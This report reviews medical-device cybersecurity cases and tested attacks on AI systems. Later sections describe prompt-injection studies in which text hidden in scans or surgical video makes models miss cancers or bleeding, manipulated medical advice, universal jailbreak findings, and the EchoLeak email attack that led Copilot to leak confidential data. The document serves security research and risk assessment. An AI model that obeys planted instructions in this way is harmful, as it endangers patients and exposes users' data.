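| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old firmware reloads because the update is incomplete | 0.161% | 749 |
| Programmed settings are lost | 0.023% | 107 |
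| Diagnostic data are lost | None reported | – |
| The device stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

No similar figure existed for attacks, but it is possible to calculate how common they would have to be for the update to do more good than harm. Updating all the pacemakers would cause about 14 complete failures. Suppose the pacemakers had an average of seven years of service left, the update would block every attack, and each attack would disable one device. The update would then prevent more failures than it caused if there would otherwise have been more than two attacks a year across the country.

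One year without a recorded attack does not show whether the true rate is above or below two attacks a year, because the upper bound is three even if every attack is detected. Five such years would lower the bound to 0.6, which would favour not updating the firmware. But if only one attack in ten were detected, the bound after five years would be six, and the update could again be the safer choice.

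The calculation treats a failure in the clinic and a failure caused by an attacker as equally bad, which understates the case for updating. In the clinic, a doctor is present and knows what has just happened, whereas an attacker could strike while the patient was alone and could perhaps repeat the attack on others. But malfunctions are close to certain if enough people get the update, and the attacks may never happen. A doctor might therefore reasonably hesitate to update a pacing-dependent patient's device.

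#### Results after 406,000 updates

Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports on about 406,000 pacemakers and ICDs that doctors had updated worldwide. About 130 patients (0.032%) had complications of any kind. The most common was discomfort from the backup pacing (0.020%). Minor harms such as dizziness or breathlessness occurred in 0.007% of patients, and major harms such as fainting in 0.0002%, or roughly one patient. About 16 others (0.004%) needed additional surgery.

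About 1 in 2,000 pacemaker updates had complications, compared with 1 in 9,000 ICD updates. Some ICD surgery resulted from an existing hardware fault that could leave the device stuck in backup mode after the update. Abbott expected new programmer software to avoid this problem and halve the overall rate of additional surgery to 0.002%.

The 2017 table includes malfunctions that a patient may never notice, such as reloading the old firmware, so these results do not match it line by line. The rates of the most serious outcomes are close, however. In the earlier updates 0.003% of devices failed completely, and 0.004% of patients needed surgery after this one, so the forecast was about right. Independent data would be more convincing, because Abbott compiled these figures and wanted more doctors to install the update.

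FDA could have had such data earlier. In a *JAMA* commentary that Fierce Healthcare summarises, the cardiologist Daniel Kramer and Kevin Fu, who had worked on the 2008 study, argued for a formal pilot, with published results, to measure adverse events and practical difficulties as clinics began installing the update. Because the flaw had no known attacks, a few months' delay to run such a pilot might have been reasonable.

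#### How many patients went without

By September 2019, about 25% of Abbott's active pacemakers and ICDs had the new firmware. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures.

Published uptake figures do not separate refusals from other reasons the remaining 75% went without the update. Some patients may not have had a suitable visit, and some doctors may never have raised the subject. Some doctors evidently did decline, since Abbott's instructions explain how to find the update again after declining it. Declining was not necessarily a mistake, because FDA's 2017 notice had asked doctors to decide whether the update was appropriate for each patient. By 2019, Abbott was reporting that it and FDA recommended the update for all eligible patients.

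Elsevier's *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022), a press release about a case report by Qian, Channels and colleagues, gives a similar figure of 24%. It suggests as a reason that doctors may not have treated the update as a priority because nobody knew of a patient harmed by a cyberattack on a heart implant. If so, the lack of reported harm influenced decisions in clinics, even though it carries little weight in FDA's method for classifying the vulnerability.

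#### Harm from a partly installed fix

The same case report describes a woman who went to an emergency department after her Abbott ICD shocked her twice without warning. Her bedside transmitter had the security patch, but her ICD still ran the old firmware. The two had connected and disconnected several times in a short period, which the ICD registered as a possible cyberattack, and it switched to backup mode.

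In backup mode, the ICD delivers a shock for any heart rhythm above 146 beats per minute. The patient had a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, with rates above 150. The ICD recorded no electrocardiograms during the shocks, but Qian and colleagues concluded that it had most likely shocked her for a rhythm that did not need a shock. Doctors restored the settings, installed the new firmware and sent her home.

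This was the first reported case, though almost 75% of the affected ICDs had the same combination of new transmitter software and old firmware. The patient was injured without any attacker being involved, because only half of the safeguard was in place, and nobody had recorded the kind of attack it was meant to prevent. The doctors regarded the case as another reason to finish the update. It also shows that patients in 2017 who were weighing the risk of the update against the risk of an attack faced a third risk if they waited, which came from patching the transmitter.

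### Medtronic's programmers, implants and insulin pumps

FDA issued three alerts about Medtronic products in less than nine months, with different advice each time. The first, in October 2018, concerned the CareLink programmers that clinics use with Medtronic's heart implants. These machines could download new software over the internet without checking that they were using Medtronic's encrypted virtual private network. An intruder could exploit this to change how the machine worked.

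FDA knew of no patient harm. On 5 October it approved an update that blocked the programmers from Medtronic's download network. Clinics could keep using them, but a Medtronic representative had to bring new software on a USB drive. The change reduced one security risk but made updates less convenient, and it may have delayed later ones, including security updates.

#### Conexus telemetry

In March 2019, FDA warned about Conexus, the radio system that Medtronic's ICDs and related implants use to communicate with programmers and home monitors. Conexus had no encryption and did not check whether devices communicating with it were authorised, so someone nearby could intercept or alter the signals.

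There were no known attacks on patients when FDA issued *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Affecting Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices, Programmers, and Home Monitors* (2019), which addressed patients and caregivers as well as doctors. FDA recommended that everyone keep using the devices as intended. It advised patients to use only home monitors obtained from their health care providers, and clinics to keep programmers on well-managed, secure networks.

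Medtronic (2019) told patients that access to the Conexus signal would not necessarily let someone control an implant or change its settings. The distinction is useful, but it came from the implants' manufacturer. Medtronic later supplied updates that an implant receives automatically at its next clinic check. Automatic updates probably reach more patients than Abbott's method, in which a doctor has to choose to install the firmware, but they leave less room to discuss the risks.

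Patients vary in how much they want to discuss cybersecurity risk. In *What Should Cardiac Patients Know About Device Cybersecurity Prior to Implantation?* (Zeitler and Kramer, 2021), two physicians suggest ways to explain this risk before an implant and at later visits. For a patient deciding whether to have a defibrillator, the risk of an attack with no recorded cases is likely to matter little compared with the chance that the device will save their life.

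#### MiniMed insulin pumps

The third alert, in June 2019, was about older MiniMed insulin pumps. An unauthorised person could change the settings and deliver so much insulin that the patient's blood sugar fell dangerously low. They could also interrupt the insulin, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. FDA again knew of no injuries from an attack.

No update could fix these pumps, so Medtronic recalled 11 models and FDA recommended that patients replace them. While they waited for replacements, patients were to keep the pump and connected devices within their control, keep the serial number private and check their glucose regularly. Each patient had to learn to use a new pump but did not need surgery, because an insulin pump is worn outside the body.

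In 2022, FDA warned that someone could gain access to MiniMed 600 series pumps and change the amount of insulin delivered, but only if they were nearby while the pump was pairing with another component. FDA's advice was milder than in 2019. It passed on Medtronic's precautions and did not tell patients to replace the pumps. The possible harm was much the same as in 2019, but an attacker would have much less time to act.

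### Shared software, monitors and imaging systems

The other cases involve products that many patients share. In March 2020, the FDA warned about SweynTooth, a group of 12 vulnerabilities in Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio technology used in many kinds of medical device. An attacker within range could crash a device, bypass its security or reach functions meant only for authorised users. Software that exploited the flaws in some situations was already public, but the FDA knew of no adverse events linked to them.

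No single company could fix SweynTooth, so FDA asked each manufacturer to identify its affected products, assess the risk and develop patches. The cost therefore depended on the product, and software alone can't fix every flaw. When Fresenius Kabi dealt with a different set of flaws in its Agilia infusion system in 2021, it found that about 1,200 pumps would need hardware changes.

In December 2021, FDA issued an alert about Log4j, a software library that records events and is used by many businesses and some medical devices. Unlike SweynTooth, Log4j was already under widespread attack across several industries. FDA still gave manufacturers broadly the same advice, which was to check whether their devices were affected, evaluate the risk and plan a fix. It knew of no confirmed adverse events affecting medical devices. It did not tell hospitals to stop using devices that contained Log4j, despite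 the attacks on other users of the library.

#### Patient monitors

In January 2025, the FDA warned about Contec CMS8000 and Epsimed MN-120 patient monitors, which display vital signs such as heartbeat and blood pressure. HealthExec's *FDA warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in patient monitors* reports that someone outside the hospital could control a monitor and possibly use it to enter the wider network. The FDA knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths.

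No patch was available at the time. FDA advised people who relied on a monitor's remote features to unplug it and find an alternative. Others could keep using it at the bedside if they disconnected the network cable and switched off its wireless functions. This advice was more precise than telling everyone to stop or continue, because it depended on whether the patient needed the function that created the risk. A hospital that followed it lost central monitoring for those patients and needed staff to check on them more often.

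Another monitor recall, of the iM8 series, began that October. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1154-2026* (2026) reproduces the official entry, which gives the reason as a letter from FDA about "potential cybersecurity issues". The company started the recall voluntarily, and the entry describes no attack.

#### IntelePACS

The most recent case concerns IntelePACS, Intelerad's software for storing medical images and sharing them with doctors. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, reports that an attacker could take over an administrator's session, change or delete patients' studies, and lock legitimate users out. The article describes no actual attack. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it developed patches, and imaging could continue.

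FDA classified the recall as Class II, the middle of three classes. This means that the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or that the chance of serious harm is remote. The classification supports the conclusion that FDA uses the same recall system for vulnerabilities in code and physical defects, but not Yesil's stronger conclusion that regulators now treat the two as equally urgent.

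Other imaging software has had similar recalls. According to FDA's recall database, someone could identify the login details used for servicing several GE Healthcare Centricity products and potentially manipulate patient data. Iversen (March 2026) reported in *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall* that some versions of Centricity Universal Viewer could expose users' login details on local workstations. An altered scan could lead to a wrong diagnosis, but a doctor may have other tests or earlier images to compare it with. Doctors rarely have a similar check for a wrong dose that is already in a patient's vein.

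### Why the advice differed

The table sets FDA's advice, or the manufacturer's in the case of IntelePACS, beside two features that might explain it:

| Case | Attacker's route | Fix at the time of the alert | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbiq pump, 2015 | Hospital network | Disconnection | Switch to another pump |
| Abbott pacemakers, 2017 | Nearby radio | Firmware update | Discuss the update at the next regular visit |
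| Medtronic programmers, 2018 | Software download network | Update blocking the download network | Keep using them |
| Conexus implants, 2019 | Nearby radio | Updates still to come | Keep using them as intended |
| Older MiniMed pumps, 2019 | Nearby radio | None possible | Replace the pump |
| SweynTooth, 2020 | Bluetooth range | Varied by manufacturer | Manufacturers should assess and patch |
| Contec monitors, 2025 | Remote access | None | Disconnect, or stop using if remote features are needed |
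| IntelePACS, 2026 | Administrator's session | Patches in development | Restrict access |

Severity explains little of the difference in FDA's responses. An attack on a Symbiq pump, a MiniMed pump or a Conexus implant could kill the patient, yet FDA advised replacing only the pumps. Menon's ratings do not explain the difference either, because they put 17 of 18 cases in one category.

The possibility of remote attack seems to matter for some devices. An intruder outside the building can try many targets at little personal risk, which helps to explain the advice on Contec monitors. But FDA also recommended replacing MiniMed pumps, although an attacker had to be close to one, and clinics kept programmers that could be attacked over a network.

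The factor that best fits these cases is how much giving up the device would burden the patient, compared with any other remedy. Hospitals could buy other infusion pumps and patients could wear other insulin pumps, and neither the Symbiq nor the older MiniMed had a satisfactory fix. Removing a pacemaker or an ICD requires surgery, which risks infection and other complications. Keeping an implant with an unpatched flaw may therefore be safer than replacing it, as FDA evidently judged with Conexus.

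Publicity appears to have affected the timing of FDA's actions more than the content of its advice. FDA issued its alerts about the LifeCare pumps and the St. Jude implants after outsiders decided to publish. The St. Jude flaw received much attention from investors and the press, but FDA still told patients to wait for their next regular appointment. There is no way to know how quickly FDA would have acted if the same researchers had reported the flaw privately.

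Eight cases are too few to separate these influences properly. They also probably overstate how often a laboratory finding leads to a recall or public warning, because FDA does not publish an alert for every vulnerability that researchers report, and a flaw that a manufacturer fixed quietly would not appear among them.

### Attacks that did disrupt care

The cyberattacks that clearly disrupted treatment took other routes. In May 2017, three months before the pacemaker recall, the WannaCry malware spread around the world through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, encrypting files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, and some diverted ambulances. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

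WannaCry infected some medical devices, including scanners that ran Windows, because they had the same flaw as office computers. Its makers do not seem to have targeted medical devices. In the pacemaker and pump attacks, by contrast, researchers took control of a clinical function.

In April 2021, attackers hit the cloud service of Elekta, a Swedish company that makes radiotherapy equipment and software. The attack affected more than 170 facilities, and some had to postpone cancer treatment because the data and software they relied on were unavailable. The attackers did not need to alter radiation doses to disrupt care.

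Neither attack is among FDA's 18 alerts, which cover vulnerabilities, not incidents. Similar attacks have continued. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that the people who wrote new US guidelines on imaging security warn that cyberattacks on health care have reached unprecedented levels, with radiology departments particularly exposed. Imaging software such as IntelePACS is both a medical product and part of a hospital's ordinary IT, so device risks and IT risks increasingly overlap.

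### Whether the effort went to the wrong risk

A critic could conclude from this record that manufacturers and regulators worked on the wrong problem. Installing Abbott's firmware took more than 20,000 hours, counting only three minutes for each of 406,000 updates, and about 16 patients needed further surgery. The updates addressed an attack that nobody is known to have tried on a patient. Meanwhile, hospitals lost access to their records and treatment systems through unpatched Windows computers and a supplier's cloud.

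Attackers' motives strengthen this criticism. A criminal who encrypts a hospital's files can demand a ransom because the hospital urgently needs them back. It is much less obvious how someone would profit from disabling a stranger's pacemaker. The absence of such attacks may therefore reflect a lasting lack of interest, in which case the money would have done more good if hospitals had spent it on backups and routine patching.

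If a patch stops an attack, no patient is injured, so the patch will look unnecessary afterwards. This argument is generally sound, but it can be used to justify almost any precaution, so it helps to check whether the precaution was actually in place.

Two years after the first firmware release for Abbott's implants, there were still no known attacks. The firmware mostly does not explain this, because about three-quarters of the active devices still lacked the update. Either few people tried to attack the implants, or attacks happened and nobody recognised them. The patch for the bedside transmitter, which needed no clinic visit, reached nearly 100% of the transmitters in active use, so it may have prevented remote attacks.

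Attacks on devices could go undetected. In 2020, FDA warned that an attack on GE Healthcare systems that collect data from patient monitors could pass for normal network traffic. An attacker could interfere with the alarms, and staff might notice only that a monitor had failed to sound. This possibility weakens the critic's claim that attacks on devices do not happen, but it does not show that any have occurred.

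Some measures protect both devices and hospitals' general systems, although the critic also assumes that securing devices takes resources away from protecting those systems. For the GE systems, FDA recommended separating the monitors' network from the rest of the hospital's, which makes it harder for an intruder to reach the monitors and for malware on an office computer to spread to them. Updating a pacemaker's firmware has no such benefit for the hospital.

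The criticism is therefore strongest against fixes that carry a risk to the patient and protect only one device. The firmware update for Abbott's pacemakers was a close decision in 2017, and FDA was right to let doctors and patients decline it. The transmitter patch was much easier to justify at the time because it closed a remote route into the implants with little downside. Still, Abbott and FDA could have done more to ensure that ICDs with old firmware would work safely with it.

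## Attacks on AI systems shown in controlled tests

In controlled tests, researchers have made AI models overlook tumours, miss bleeding during surgery and recommend dangerous drugs. Government testers have also found ways around the safeguards of every general-purpose model they have tested. Success rates are often high, but most of these tests leave out something a risk assessment needs, such as how an attacker would reach the system or whether a doctor would notice the error.

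### Altered images

The early medical work concerned classifiers, AI models that sort images into categories such as "benign" and "malignant". In a 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues described how an attacker could make such a model reverse its diagnosis by calculating changes to an image that are too slight for a person to see. They discussed insurance fraud as one motive, since a clinic has a reason to alter an image if its payment depends on an algorithm's reading.

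This kind of attack takes some skill, and the attacker generally needs the model itself, or one that resembles it, to calculate the changes. A doctor looking at the altered image would see nothing suspicious and could still diagnose it correctly, because its visible content is the same. Later researchers found that models that read text as well as images can be attacked more simply, by writing words on the picture.

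### Text hidden in scans

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. Three came from each of six sources: CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. The researchers asked each model to describe the image, then repeated the request with a planted instruction to ignore the tumour. They put the instruction in the written request, in the image, or in another image shown just before it. The study included 594 attacks on four models:

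| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attack made every model much worse. Even without it, the models missed between 17% and 41% of the cancers, although the researchers had chosen ones that looked highly suspicious. A hospital should not have relied on any of these models alone. All 18 images showed a cancer, so the test did not measure whether planted text could make a model report a tumour in a healthy patient.

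Against GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text worked about as well as large, clear text. Faint text was less effective against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which missed 33% of cancers instead of 58%. A person looking at the image may therefore not notice the attack, but could still notice the tumour. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer has a good chance of catching the mistake. But if the hospital uses the AI to decide which scans to read first, the radiologist may not open that scan for days.

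The attacker needs access only to the image before it reaches the model, not to the model itself. Clusmann and colleagues suggest several routes, including discs from outside clinics and malicious browser extensions, but did not test them. They gave the altered images to the models directly, so their success rates apply only once an altered image has arrived. The chance of that happening is still unknown.

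They also tested three defences: instructing the models to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and combining the two. None of these worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%, which is still far too high for cancer diagnosis.

### False readings in surgical video

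Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, ran a similar test on video. They collected 100 clips, most of them 30 seconds long, for eight tasks such as spotting bleeding, a polyp or a sponge left in the abdomen. They ran each clip three times under each of six conditions. The table gives the share of correct answers in three of these:

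| Model | No attack | False statement in the written question | False statement on screen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Text in only the first or last frame did less damage. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 71% or 73%.

The attack could also cause false alarms. When false text on the screen indicated bleeding, Qwen's accuracy on clips without any bleeding fell from 70% to 3%. In another test, the researchers disguised the false text as an ordinary equipment readout. GPT-o4-mini-high recognised real bleeding in 50% of runs, the same as with the undisguised text and down from 80% without an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro still recognised it in 93%. Each of these tests used only ten clips, so small differences between models mean little.

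Zhang and colleagues conclude that a human watching the video is not a sufficient safeguard. This is a judgement, since they did not test any surgical teams. A surgeon will often see the same bleeding, but a detector is most useful when the surgeon has missed the bleeding, and then there may be nobody to correct it. The researchers also acknowledge that there is little evidence of how common such attacks are in practice.

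Most of the planted text in this study was a false finding rather than an order to the model. A model may treat such text as a report from another machine, and a human assistant might also believe such a report. Part of the problem is therefore misplaced trust in false records, which a filter that looks only for hidden commands would miss.

The same weakness appears when there is no attacker. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes a test of 20 language models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing false health claims. Some of these prompts were real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*, which appears to describe the same study but counts nine models, reports that the models accepted the misinformation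 in 32% of the original prompts. A doctor who writes the wrong advice in a note by mistake could cause the same failure.

### Manipulated medical advice

The highest success rate in a clinical test is 94.4%, from Lee and colleagues' simulated conversations. Scimex's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts* reports that the attacks succeeded 91.7% of the time where the potential harm was extreme, and that the models recommended thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to pregnant women. The manipulation often carried over into later replies and worked on both flagship and smaller models.

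Nobody in the simulation could question the advice before acting on it. A real patient would need a prescription for thalidomide, so a doctor or pharmacist could intervene. With a herbal supplement from a shop, the patient may be the only person who sees the recommendation. The attacker also has to get the manipulative text into the patient's conversation, for instance through compromised software on the patient's computer, a step the simulation did not test.

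Developers have since replaced many of the models in these clinical studies, and newer ones do better on general tests of prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published with the model in June, reports that it had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described that model as Anthropic's most robust so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. These benchmarks test AI agents that use software tools, so they do not show how often false text on a scan would mislead the newer models.

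### Universal jailbreaks and the time they take

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that break the developer's rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

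AISI compared the effort needed to get past the safeguards of two systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons and other misuse of biology. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique against the earlier system, but more than 7 hours to get past the later one, which required inventing a new technique. This roughly 40-fold increase is probably the clearest evidence that safeguards can improve.

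The improvement is uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A user who downloads a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer cannot patch that copy.

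Expert hours are a useful measure of exploitability, but they can overstate or understate it. AISI's testers have had help that criminals lack. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some of the guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also disabled some defences so that they could test others separately. An outsider would probably need longer. But 7 hours is only one working day, and if the person who finds the jailbreak publishes it, everyone else can use it in minutes.

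The time needed to jailbreak a model also does not measure how much harm its answers could do. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test does not check whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it. In a separate AISI study, non-experts who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. The result suggests that AI answers can give real help on such tasks, although a written protocol is still several steps from a weapon.

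AISI's more recent tests have focused on cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious request in the test, including tasks the model carried out over several steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI supplied the requests, so AISI did not choose easy ones. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

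### What developers and bug hunters found

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that government, private and internal teams had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. The company still expected someone to find one eventually. In the system card, it described breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

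Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a narrower jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak got past the safeguards but gave an attacker almost nothing that other models couldn't already provide.

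For this reason, Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that starts with how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further gets the lowest rating, whatever its other features. Anthropic illustrates this with the Log4j flaw of 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Severity works differently for an infusion pump, because an overdose is just as dangerous if other pumps have the same weakness.

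Outsiders have disputed how well Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for reports of AI vulnerabilities, said it already had 11 jailbreaks for the model on file when one made headlines. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such findings, and the number alone does not show what the jailbreaks unlocked. In another disputed case, SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic was judging its own product, so an independent assessment would be more convincing.

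As of September, the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for the successor model, Fable 5.1. This does not rule out jailbreaks in the three lower bands of its scale that still count as harmful.

OpenAI publishes a refusal rate. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

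1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

For the older model, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal. OpenAI also monitors accounts and runs separate classifiers, so it may stop the attacker before the tenth attempt or block an answer that the model produced. The calculation shows only that a refusal rate per request can make the risk from a persistent attacker look much smaller than it is.

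### Defences against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies how a defence responds and changes the attack to get around it. Two sets of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models suggest that a defence can do very well against a fixed list of known attacks and still fail against an adaptive attacker.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four models by an independent research non-profit. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components, recombined these automatically, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one:

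| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks; $58 for a jailbreak covering every area tested |

Human experts had more success against GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

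These results are compatible because OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks before FAR.AI's test, and FAR.AI used existing techniques while AISI's experts could invent new ones. FAR.AI warns that finding no universal jailbreak in its test does not certify a model as secure, and that its cost estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, adding human expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The test is therefore better at identifying weak safeguards than at confirming strong ones. A model that someone can break for $58 is clearly easy to exploit, but the $14,000 figure applies to only one way of searching for jailbreaks.

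Automation may also reduce the expert labour that adaptive attacks require. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers develop similar tools, hours of expert labour will become a less useful measure of how hard a model is to break.

### Why blocking one jailbreak leaves others

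The manufacturer of the implant in FDA's example can find and remove the hardcoded password. An engineer can then try the old password on an updated device to confirm that it no longer works. The device may have other flaws, but an attacker can't bring this one back by changing the wording of an attack.

A jailbreak is one of a very large number of inputs that could produce the same forbidden answer. Training a model to refuse one input also makes it more likely to refuse similar ones, so fewer of them work. But no line of code contains the jailbreak, and nobody can list and test every remaining input. Chase and colleagues point out that an AI model may also give different responses to the same input, and that engineers cannot trace its reasoning step by step as they can with ordinary software. Even a successful retest therefore does not prove that a fix will always work.

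In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, whereas removing a password blocks every attack that relies on it. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. A developer can always block more attacks of this kind by refusing more requests, but at some point the model stops being useful. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

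Ordinary software products have the same problem, since a pump with its hardcoded password removed will still have undiscovered bugs. Anthropic makes a similar comparison, though it adds that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. The similarity is much weaker for a single finding. Programmers can even close some entire classes of software flaw, such as SQL injection, which they can prevent by sending commands and data to the database separately. Developers do not yet have an equally reliable way to separate commands from data in a language model.

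Updates make the difference larger. An exploit for a pacemaker normally keeps working until someone installs new firmware, which three-quarters of Abbott's patients still lacked after two years. The developer of a hosted AI model can block a reported jailbreak for every user, so a published success rate may be out of date within days. But an update can also make a model easier to misuse. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. More capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards either. The UK AI Security Institute found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

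Although a device manufacturer can treat a hardcoded password as resolved once testers have confirmed the fix, an AI developer that has blocked a reported jailbreak still has to estimate how hard the next one will be to find. The developer has to repeat that estimate whenever the model or its safeguards change.

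## Recorded attacks on AI systems and misuse of them

As of December 2026, spies and criminals use AI models to break into computers, sometimes after jailbreaking the models, and thousands of web pages contain text meant to redirect AI agents. But there seems to be no public record of anyone misleading a clinical AI system outside a test, or using a jailbreak to help carry out a biological attack. Anyone who argues from a lack of observed abuse therefore has to check the record for the particular kind of attack.

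### Altered images and clinical tools

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues suggested that clinics might alter images to collect insurance payments. No such fraud appears to have been reported since. The closest official statement is from FDA, which says it knows of no targeted attack on a device in clinical use. That statement covers only the vulnerabilities in FDA's alerts up to January 2025.

The lack of reported fraud is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a clinic that altered an image would also control the original. The patient might be unharmed, and the insurer would receive a normal-looking scan with an algorithm's diagnosis attached. Unless the insurer had a doctor reread the scan, no one with a reason to complain would have a way to detect the fraud.

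There are no publicly known cases of prompt injection in clinical tools either, but Zhang and colleagues noted that there is little evidence about how often it happens. A hospital assistant that reads referral letters has much the same weakness as an office assistant that reads email, and more is known about office assistants.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how it functions. By January 2025 they had a working attack, which they called EchoLeak, and reported it privately to Microsoft.

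In the attack, an outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email with instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, it retrieves the email along with internal files, follows the instructions, and passes confidential information to a server the outsider controls. The employee does not have to click on anything, and Copilot's answer does not mention the email. Microsoft had installed several defences against this kind of attack, but the researchers found a way past each of them.

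Microsoft tried a fix in April, discovered related problems in May, and completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until June to publish. Aim's co-founder told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a repair, and that it took that long partly because the flaw was so new that Microsoft had to find and educate the right teams.

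*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 ("critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 ("high"). Both assessments agreed that an attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack of the same name as the first known case of "weaponizing" prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in commercial use. Researchers carried out the attack, and Microsoft reported no evidence of exploitation in the wild. EchoLeak was therefore a proof of concept, although businesses were using the product.

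Microsoft's statement deserves more weight than a similar one from a pump manufacturer because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Once the company knew how the attack worked, it could search its records for earlier uses. The usefulness of that search would depend on how long Microsoft keeps the records and whether they contain the relevant detail. Customers were much less able to detect the attack, since an employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

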